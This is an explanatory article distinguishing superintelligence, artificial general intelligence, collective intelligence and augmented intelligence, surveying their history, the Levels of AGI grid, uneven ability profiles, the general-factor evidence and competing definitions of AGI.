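# Superintelligence and the terms confused with it: artificial general intelligence, collective intelligence and augmented intelligence

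## What the four terms mean and why they are confused

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains. Most writers have a machine in mind, which is more fully called artificial superintelligence (ASI). Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are levels of ability, while collective intelligence describes a group and augmented intelligence describes a way of using machines. The four terms appear together in business plans, laws and newspapers, and people often treat them as synonyms.

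A vendor might tell a manager that "our platform brings superintelligence to your teams". Strictly, this means software that beats the best human experts at nearly everything, which no company sells. The vendor may instead mean a general assistant that does most office work about as well as an ordinary employee, which is close to AGI. Or the platform may pool what the staff know so that a team can solve problems its members could not solve alone, which is collective intelligence. It may also just give each employee better advice and leave the decision to them, which is augmented intelligence. The vendor's sentence could refer to any of these products, although they differ in price, risk and who answers for a mistake.

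### The basic words

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. A survey of the technical literature two decades ago collected more than seventy, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence defines it as the ability to achieve a goal, which fits a person, a program or a company equally well, but arguably also fits a thermostat. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a stricter measure that averages an agent's success over every task a computer could pose, with more weight on the simpler tasks, though nobody can run that test. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, concludes from this measure that intelligence lies on a continuum, so AGI and superintelligence are regions of one scale and need no sharp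 border between them.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the broad category. Joe Sutherland, who directs a center for AI learning, describes it in Emory University's *Q&A* (2025) as a set of technologies that automate tasks or mimic decisions humans normally make. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues used the phrase in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, and the Oxford English Dictionary also dates it to 1955. Mullins (2022), in *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, found it in a description of a robot in a 1951 pulp magazine. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) points out that there are no generally accepted conditions for counting as AI, and that popular talk conflates the tools people use today with things the paper regards as speculative, including AGI and superintelligence.

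Narrow AI performs well only at one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is the usual example, and AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more valuable one. A good chess program beats every living player but cannot draft a letter. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaFold as a superintelligence because it is narrow, however far ahead of humans it is in its own field.

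AGI is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, though the exact threshold is disputed. Such a system could, for example, prepare a budget one week and learn customs law the next without anyone rebuilding it. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 while writing about military technology, and Legg and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularized it in the following decade.

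Superintelligence is hypothetical. A superintelligent system would diagnose illness better than the best physicians, negotiate better than the best diplomats, and have a similar lead in nearly every other field. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its now familiar definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998).

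Collective intelligence is the ability of a group of people, machines or both to solve problems together. Most people have used one example, Wikipedia, which no contributor could have written alone and which grew without an editor-in-chief's plan. Thomas Malone, a professor of management at MIT, defines the term in *Collective Intelligence* as groups of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent, a definition broad enough to include companies and markets. According to *What Is Collective Intelligence?*, a book chapter that surveys the field, the philosopher Pierre Lévy gave the term its modern form in a 1994 book written with the early Internet in mind.

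Augmented intelligence is the use of machines to improve human thinking and decisions while a person stays in charge. For example, a loan officer might read a program's estimate of the risk, disagree with it and approve the loan anyway. The engineer Douglas Engelbart set out the idea in a 1962 report. Some writers prefer the term "intelligence amplification".

### Four questions that separate the terms

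Genewein and colleagues remark that "super" raises obvious questions about which tasks are meant and which humans are the comparison. Similarly, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) maps the prominent definitions of AGI on two axes, the abilities a definition requires and how wide their scope must be. These distinctions are enough for comparing one machine with another. When the comparison includes groups and assisted people, a reader also has to ask who or what the speaker is calling intelligent.

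In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, meaning one of the most capable systems of its day. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the two sides of the argument that followed largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. More testing could not have helped much, because nobody had settled beforehand what result would decide the matter.

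Four questions apply to any sentence that uses one of these terms: who or what does the speaker call intelligent, over how many kinds of task, compared with whom, and what evidence would show it? The people named in the third answer are the comparison group. The choice of group matters because a system that outperforms a median adult may still be far worse than a specialist.

| Term | What the term describes | Who or what? | How many kinds of task? | Compared with whom? | Shown by what? |
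|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | A level of ability | A machine | Most kinds of thinking | Usually a median adult; in stricter definitions, experts | Results on many unlike tasks, including unfamiliar ones |
| Superintelligence | A level of ability | Any intellect; a machine in the case of ASI | Almost all | The best experts, or large organisations of them | A wide lead over those experts in nearly every field |
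| Collective intelligence | A group | People, machines or both | One or many | The members working alone, or other groups | The group's results on shared problems |
| Augmented intelligence | A way of using machines | A person with a machine's help | Whatever the person's work involves | The same person without the machine | The person's decisions with and without help |

The rows describe different sorts of thing, so one arrangement can belong in several of them even though the terms are not synonyms. Ten analysts who share an AI assistant and pool their findings are an example of both collective and augmented intelligence, even if the assistant is far from AGI. An AGI that only advised a human judge would be augmenting the judge's intelligence. Genewein and colleagues expect that a single ASI might consist of millions of running copies of a program, which would make it a collective as well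 as a superintelligence.

The buyer can also put these questions to the vendor. Suppose the salesperson answers that the intelligence is that of the customer's own fraud investigators, that the work is fraud cases, that the comparison is with the same investigators last year, and that the evidence is a six-month trial. Then the product is augmented intelligence, whatever term appears in the brochure, and it may be a good product.

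### Why people use the terms interchangeably

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature often uses AGI, superintelligence and Good's "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds the same with "human-level AI" and "strong AI". Even that paper shows how easily the terms are confused, because it cites a forecast of intelligence far above human level as an example of how people talk about AGI. In that forecast, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts that machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

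Some of this confusion comes from carelessness, but the people who shaped the vocabulary also used definitions broad enough to allow it. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires an intellect but not a machine. He wrote that it could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. In an *FAQ* (1998) posted to a mailing list, he added a human brain with extra circuitry, which is an extreme form of augmented intelligence. *Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, had gone further, listing four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers could wake up, large networks could wake up together with their users, people could become so closely coupled to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain. Vinge called the network and interface routes "Intelligence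 Amplification" and thought them probably easier than building an AI from nothing.

Vinge, then, saw groups and assisted people as possible routes to superintelligence. Some writers on collective intelligence go further and treat the group itself as a superintelligence. *What Is Collective Intelligence?* describes a strand of research that treats the whole Internet as a self-organizing "super-intelligence", a global brain made of human brains. Bostrom would presumably object, since in 1998 he excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a conversation. A reader of either literature gets no warning that the other uses the word differently.

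The prefix "super" also causes confusion because in everyday English it often just means very good. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, uses the Oxford English Dictionary to date this sense to 1769. The dictionary also has a sense of "superintelligence", from about 1876, that means great intellectual power, not necessarily beyond that of humans. This sense is still in use. Merriam-Webster's *superintelligence* lists an extraordinarily high degree of intelligence as its second meaning and illustrates it with teenagers in a novel whose empathy amounts to an "emotional superintelligence". Dictionary.com's *superintelligence* has a separate entry for an unusually high level of human intelligence. A vendor who calls software superintelligent and means only that it is excellent is therefore using English correctly, which makes it hard to call the claim false.

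The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order of 29 September 2026, made "Super Intelligence" the US executive branch's name for all AI. The reason, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, was that the term better "captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. This reason expresses admiration for AI without specifying how capable a system must be for the term to apply.

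Technology companies have also blurred AGI and superintelligence by using first one word and then the other for what looks like a single goal. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, one aim of the $10 billion partnership with OpenAI that Microsoft announced in January 2023 was to achieve AGI. In a September 2024 post quoted by Nerlich, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Altman increasingly prefers to name superintelligence as the goal, and that the choice between the words has become largely a matter of project management and product roadmaps. Microsoft now uses the word too, for its own "Humanist Superintelligence". In a March 2026 sentence from The Wall Street Journal that Dictionary.com gives as an example, the reporter refers to the company's drive toward "what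 it calls superintelligence", evidently not wanting to vouch for the word.

Sutherland's explanation for the shift seems to me more useful than calling it hype, if only because it predicts which word will appear where.

On this account, AGI meant the thinking machines of science fiction until some major laboratories redefined it as a program that matches or beats experts at specific tasks. ASI then took on the older, grander meaning. An article from 2010 about AGI and one from 2026 about superintelligence may therefore describe the same imagined machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* goes further, arguing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each fit their definitions to their own roadmaps and accounts of risk. Motive is harder to establish than a change of vocabulary, but a buyer or regulator has reason to ask for the definition either way.

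Glossaries sometimes add to the confusion. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay, has a table of AI types that starts with narrow AI and ends with superintelligence. The second row lists augmented intelligence under "Related Terms" as another name for "Tool AI". The definitions are careful, but because the table runs from narrow AI to superintelligence, a hurried reader may conclude that augmented intelligence is more capable than a chess program and will eventually develop into AGI. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, ends its topic page on superintelligence with a list of "Related entries" that begins with artificial intelligence. "Related" can mean that one thing is a kind of another, that it causes the other, or only that the same people write about both.

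The essay equates "full" AGI with superhuman general-purpose AI, which it compares to the combined ability of a large collection of top experts. The DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues puts AGI at the level of a median human and reserves ASI for systems that exceed large groups of experts. A machine exactly as capable as such a group would therefore be AGI by the essay's definition, but far past AGI and at the threshold of ASI by the report's. Both texts state their definitions openly, but confusion arises when someone combines a forecast from one with a definition from the other.

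Finally, many people have merged the two levels because they expected almost no time to pass between them. This reasoning goes back to Good, who argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Vinge applied this to human-level computers and had "little doubt" that more intelligent ones would follow shortly after. He asked what the world would look like a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two. If the gap is that short, there is little need for separate terms.

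How soon ASI would follow AGI remains an open question. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could produce faster-than-exponential growth, but they also describe frictions that might slow it down, such as each advance requiring more research effort than the last. They treat the size of these frictions as unresolved, and suggest that progress may come as a series of large changes rather than one great step when AGI arrives. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already outperform humans in many respects. This blurs the boundary between the two terms, although the first AGI would still fall short of ASI, which has to be superhuman at virtually all tasks. Anyone who uses the terms interchangeably is in effect taking a position on how quickly that remaining gap will close.

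### Who first used the word "superintelligence"

In September 2026, when readers were looking for definitions because of the US order, an explainer from the Indian outlet Business Today said that the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann first used the word "superintelligence" in the early 1950s. The explainer gives no source, and the claim is wrong. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use to about 1822, some eighty years before von Neumann was born. Nerlich, working from the Oxford English Dictionary, gives the same year and says the word then referred to God. From 1839 it could also mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and in the 1870s it came to mean great intellectual power.

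The mistake probably grew out of a real remark. In *John von Neumann*, a tribute published the year after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The passage uses the word "singularity" but does not mention intelligent machines, and Ulam does not date the conversation. Vinge, who did more than most to popularise the singularity and had good reason to claim von Neumann as a predecessor, took the remark to be about ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds. Von Neumann may have used the word "superintelligence" elsewhere, but he could not have been the first.

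It is harder to say when the word was first applied to machines. Good's term was "ultraintelligent machine". The earliest uses of "superintelligence" that Nerlich found in a database of English-language news were in a 1977 review of *Michaelmas*, a novel by Algis Budrys about a newsman with a powerful, self-aware AI, and a 1981 article on the coming debate over whether to build extremely intelligent machines. Older uses may well exist in books and magazines. Vinge was already using the word for fast-thinking machines in 1993, and Bostrom published his definition in 1998, though the explainer also traces the modern concept to Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*.

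## Judging whether a system is narrow or general

A buyer can find out how many kinds of task a system handles without knowing how it works inside. The buyer can list the tasks its developers built it for, try it on others, and record the range of tasks it can do separately from how well it does each one.

A supplier might sell a program that finds the sender, date and amount on invoices. To test whether it is general, an accountant could ask it to summarise a lease, write a polite letter to a late payer, and learn a filing rule that the company invented last week. If it fails at all of these, it is narrow, even if it reads invoices more accurately than any clerk. A program that can do them is general to some degree, even if the results are mediocre. Sometimes the supplier has wrapped a general model in software that blocks everything except invoices. The product is then narrow but the model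 inside it is still general, which matters if someone bypasses that software.

It is hard to find tasks that are new to a model, because developers train on enormous collections of material and outsiders rarely know what is in them. In summer 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but only tied with two other models on a separate puzzle test called Witness. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes this as consistent with training on similar puzzles. Tasks that the buyer writes and keeps private are therefore better evidence than a published benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). The record of any test should also state which tools the system had. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares testing a model without its tools to measuring the intelligence of literate people while forbidding them to write anything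 down.

### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grid

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by breadth and skill in a grid. The two columns are for breadth. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows show how a system's performance compares with that of people.

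| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online piecework by people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
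| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in older versions) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None; such a system would be an ASI |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". The grid also lists those essays and that code as examples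 of Competent narrow AI, which may be why Krakauer wrongly reports that it puts current systems in that category.

The name "Emerging AGI" can mislead, because the level requires only the ability of an unskilled person. AGI as Genewein and colleagues use the term corresponds to the Competent level. A vendor could accurately have called a 2023 chatbot "Emerging AGI", even though most people would not have recognised it as AGI.

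The grid has six grades of skill but only two of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for this and proposed five levels of generality instead. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), their own paper, describes a system at the fourth level as one that works across most human cognitive domains. A graded scale of breadth would suit the invoice program that can also summarise a lease but does little else.

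Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count and how many of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. These gaps make it hard to prove that a system belongs at a given general level. Disproving it is much easier, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

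### Placing a chess engine, AlphaFold and a frontier model

Stockfish belongs in the narrow column and the Superhuman row because it only plays chess and plays it better than any person. AlphaFold belongs in the same cell because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. Neither could move to the general column by getting better at its task, because it still couldn't do other kinds of tasks.

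It can be less obvious how far down the table a narrow system belongs. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), lists Watson among the systems that ostensibly outperform all humans at their task, because it beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Morris and colleagues rate Watson only Competent. Watson's win was impressive, but calling it "superhuman" at answering questions is a much larger claim.

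OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, belongs in the general column. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, ranks it first in tests of scientific research work, interactive 3D design and robot planning, and second in factual knowledge. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved unfamiliar puzzles in fewer steps than people, at least when running in OpenAI's own software. The grid does not require physical skill, but researchers have tested that too. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) cites half a dozen evaluations of GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller.

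Astra's row is harder to fill in. It would rate Expert or higher on many scientific tasks, but the rating depends on performance across most tasks, and there is no agreed list of them. In June 2026 Genewein and colleagues judged that the models available then were not yet general enough for AGI. A fair entry for Astra would be "general, at least Emerging, with a good case for Competent", followed by a list of the tasks at which it performs much better or worse.

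### Why narrow AI is not the same as weak AI

People often use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, but the philosopher John Searle introduced the term in a 1980 paper about whether a computer could have a mind. He used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things, and "weak AI" for the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds.

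Searle's best-known argument against strong AI imagines an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with books of Chinese symbols and English instructions for manipulating them. By following the instructions, this person can send out replies that convince someone outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that the person still does not understand Chinese. Because the argument assumes that the replies are convincing, no test of performance, however broad, could establish whether a system understands.

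A machine that outperformed every expert in every field without understanding anything would be superintelligent, but it would also be weak AI in the later sense of that phrase. A conscious machine that could only play chess would be strong AI, but narrow. As far as anyone knows, neither machine exists, but both descriptions are coherent, so "weak" is not a synonym for "narrow", nor "strong" for "general".

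Explainers draw the distinction but also blur it. Bergmann and Downie correctly say that strong AI concerns consciousness and AGI concerns performance, yet they call weak AI "generally analogous" to narrow AI. TechTalks' 2022 essay *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* complains that people conflate the terms, then attributes to Searle the idea that weak AI is narrow. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their grid because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine. A business document can safely do the same and use "narrow" only to describe a system's breadth.

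### What is wrong with the narrow, general and super ladder

Many executives first meet these terms in an explainer that sorts AI into three levels: narrow, general and super. A typical example, Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* (September 2026), classes image recognition, AI assistants and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as narrow. Bergmann and Downie likewise call nearly all current AI narrow.

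Tom's Guide is right that no existing system, including ChatGPT, is a superintelligence, and that beating people at particular tasks does not make a system one. It is also right that AGI has no universally accepted test.

The lowest level of the scale, "narrow", has come to mean anything short of AGI. Because the scale combines breadth and skill, it has no place for a system that does many things but does some of them badly. The chatbots of 2023 were such systems, and they were classed as narrow, along with chess engines.

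Bergmann and Downie class language models as narrow because they have one main task, predicting the next word in a sequence. They add that even the most versatile models have only the skills represented in their training data and cannot also learn to drive a car. But next-word prediction describes how a model is trained, and the same model can summarize a contract and write a working program, which are different kinds of work. Their point about learning is stronger. They expect a true AGI to learn from new experience in real time, as children do, and a model that cannot do this is seriously limited. That is a good reason to deny that the model is AGI, but not to put it in the same class as Stockfish.

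According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, define frontier AI as highly capable "general-purpose" models or systems. A company that signed them contradicts itself if it then tells its board that its chatbot is narrow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the competence of frontier systems across coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge as a significant departure from the narrow AI of the previous decade.

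Mislabelling a system can also lead to inadequate testing. A risk committee that believes a customer-service chatbot is narrow will test its answers about deliveries, but may never test how it responds to requests for legal advice or computer code.

TechTalks would drop the ladder because it holds that everything is narrow and that comparing real technology with AGI is like comparing horses with unicorns. The complaint about false precision is fair, but with general-purpose models, the difference between narrow and general now matters in practice. A better slide would describe each system in one line, such as "General-purpose; better than our specialists at summarising contracts; worse than a new recruit at asking for help when it needs it; tested in October on forty of our own tasks."

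### The uneven ability profile

That line mentions a strength and a weakness because a single level hides how much a system's abilities can vary. Researchers call a system "jagged" if it performs far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it in six weeks with the company's model, Claude, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics,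 and that he credits Claude with the crucial steps. Alpöge and Claude checked the argument in Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof. On 21 November, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Three days before Alpöge released the proof, Artificial Analysis had published its results for OpenAI's newest models. When GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate, and for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol it was 55%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. If a model answered 60 questions out of 100 correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers and 16 questions it declined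 to answer. Astra answers more factual questions correctly than almost any other model, but it often guesses when it should decline. In September Artificial Analysis had reported a fall in the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but by November it had risen again.

Claude did the mathematics and OpenAI's models did the guessing, so these results show unevenness across the field more than in any one system. But Astra alone is also uneven. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly failed a task about chess endgames. The agent was an excellent programmer and had already loaded a chess library that could have checked whether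 its positions were valid, but it did not use the library for this.

People have strengths and weaknesses too, but their colleagues usually learn what they are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because users cannot tell where its "holes" are. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

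An employer can ask for a profile of a system's abilities instead of a single level. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each system. Language, general knowledge and social understanding were among the strongest, while planning and keeping track of objects out of sight were among the weakest. The abilities ranked in much the same order for every system, which suggests that switching suppliers would not have fixed the weaknesses.

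### Does one general ability explain the test scores?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the pattern. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied the same idea to AI by treating 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

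Across the eight benchmarks with enough data, a model that scored well on one tended to score well on all the others, and this pattern was even stronger than in humans. For the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. Some of this was due to progress over time, since newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed that trend, the factor still explained 77%.

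The "fall" in the paper's title is less certain. One factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when the laboratories were all building larger versions of much the same design, and 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories starting to specialise, for example in code or step-by-step reasoning. Each figure is based on only seven models. The newest models showed signs of a second factor, separating those that reason well from those that recall well, but Krakauer could not confirm it because there were only four models in that group.

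Larger studies support the general factor itself. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that one factor explained 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks.

This is consistent with the uneven ability profile, because the calculation compares models with one another, not with people. If every model were very good at mathematics and very bad at planning, their scores on the two could still correlate perfectly. The factor may also be strong partly because many of the tests measure much the same thing, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* points out. Ten high benchmark scores are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and they are a poor guide to how a system will do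 at a job unlike any of the tests.

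## Choosing a definition of artificial general intelligence and testing a claim that it has arrived

A profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses helps an employer decide what to use it for, but whether the system is AGI depends on the definition. People who define AGI measure different things, such as paid work, scores on psychological tests or speed of learning, so the same model can meet one definition and fall far short of another.

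The earliest definitions already differed in this way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes Gubrud's 1997 paper, which described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take over essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg did not know of that paper when he suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Goertzel and Pennachin described an AGI as having some understanding and control of itself and being able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Their definition puts more weight on learning than Gubrud's, which is about whether a machine could stand in for a person.

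### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because it focuses on work, and most people care about AGI because of what it might do to jobs.

The charter's definition is less obviously about intelligence. A company may replace a clerk with a machine because the machine is cheap and works all night, even if it thinks much less well than the clerk. A machine might also match human thinking in areas where nobody pays for the work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes both objections, and adds that the charter leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be, and how much supervision and cost are acceptable. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects that a tester would have to keep up with an ever-growing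 list of tasks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models, including the two that lead its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its work. None met the standard it sets for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). One organisation is a small sample of the economy, but Epoch's work is presumably done mostly at a computer, which ought to suit a language model better than nursing or plumbing would. The result therefore counts against any claim that AI has passed the charter's threshold.

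Small changes of wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for even odds was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. For the full automation of labour, the date for even odds was 2116. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites both figures. The two dates are 69 years apart, although an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

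The respondents may have pictured separate tasks in one case and a whole working life in the other. A journalist could use this one survey to report that experts expect machines to overtake human workers either in the 2040s or in the next century. The researchers answered before any of the 2026 models existed, so the dates are mainly of historical interest. But the gap between them is a good reason to ask for the exact question behind any forecast of AGI.

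### A battery of psychological tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to think at least as broadly and as well as a "well-educated adult". It divides thinking ability into ten parts, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's test scores vary together. Each part is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 would be an AGI.

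| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, although OpenAI had released several newer ones. The claim that "AI is 57% of the way to AGI" is based on the score of a model from 2025.

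Even in 2025, GPT-5's total score had to be read with care because it hid a zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. One of the tests for this ability is whether a system still follows a correction later, without a reminder. The total hides the zero because it is a sum of points, so full marks in mathematics can make up for having no lasting memory.

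A geometric mean does not allow this. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. By that measure, GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4, which seems too harsh for a model that more than doubled GPT-4's total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something in between. The two averages belong to one family, in which an exponent *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

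average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati averages the results for every *p* between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth, because the harmonic mean would otherwise involve dividing by zero. The paper's text describes GPT-5's geometric mean as near zero, but its results show 16%. (Fourati also starts from a total of 58%, one point above the published figure.) The 16% results from the choice of replacement number and does not measure GPT-5's ability. With the scores in the table above, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while using a hundredth gives 39%. The 24% also depends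 partly on this arbitrary choice, so it is better read as a warning about imbalance than as a measurement.

The warning is sound. Fourati imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. For an employer who needs an assistant that remembers last week's instructions, the larger increase probably reflects the improvement better.

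Fourati also points out that 24% is close to the 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test. This is weak support, since two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing. In any case, the choice of average affects only how one describes progress. The definition requires an AGI to get full marks for every ability, and a system with full marks scores 100% on any of these averages. GPT-5 scored below 100% on all of them, so it was not an AGI.

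The battery's main advantage is that psychologists chose the ten abilities long before debates about chatbots, so a company cannot pick only the tasks its model does well. The main doubt is whether the tests mean the same thing for machines. Repeating a list of digits is a useful test of a person because it is related to other things the person can do, but that may not hold for a language model. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, which makes speed count for as much as reasoning.

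### Comparison with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten parts, but not the same ten. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they recommend measuring it separately.

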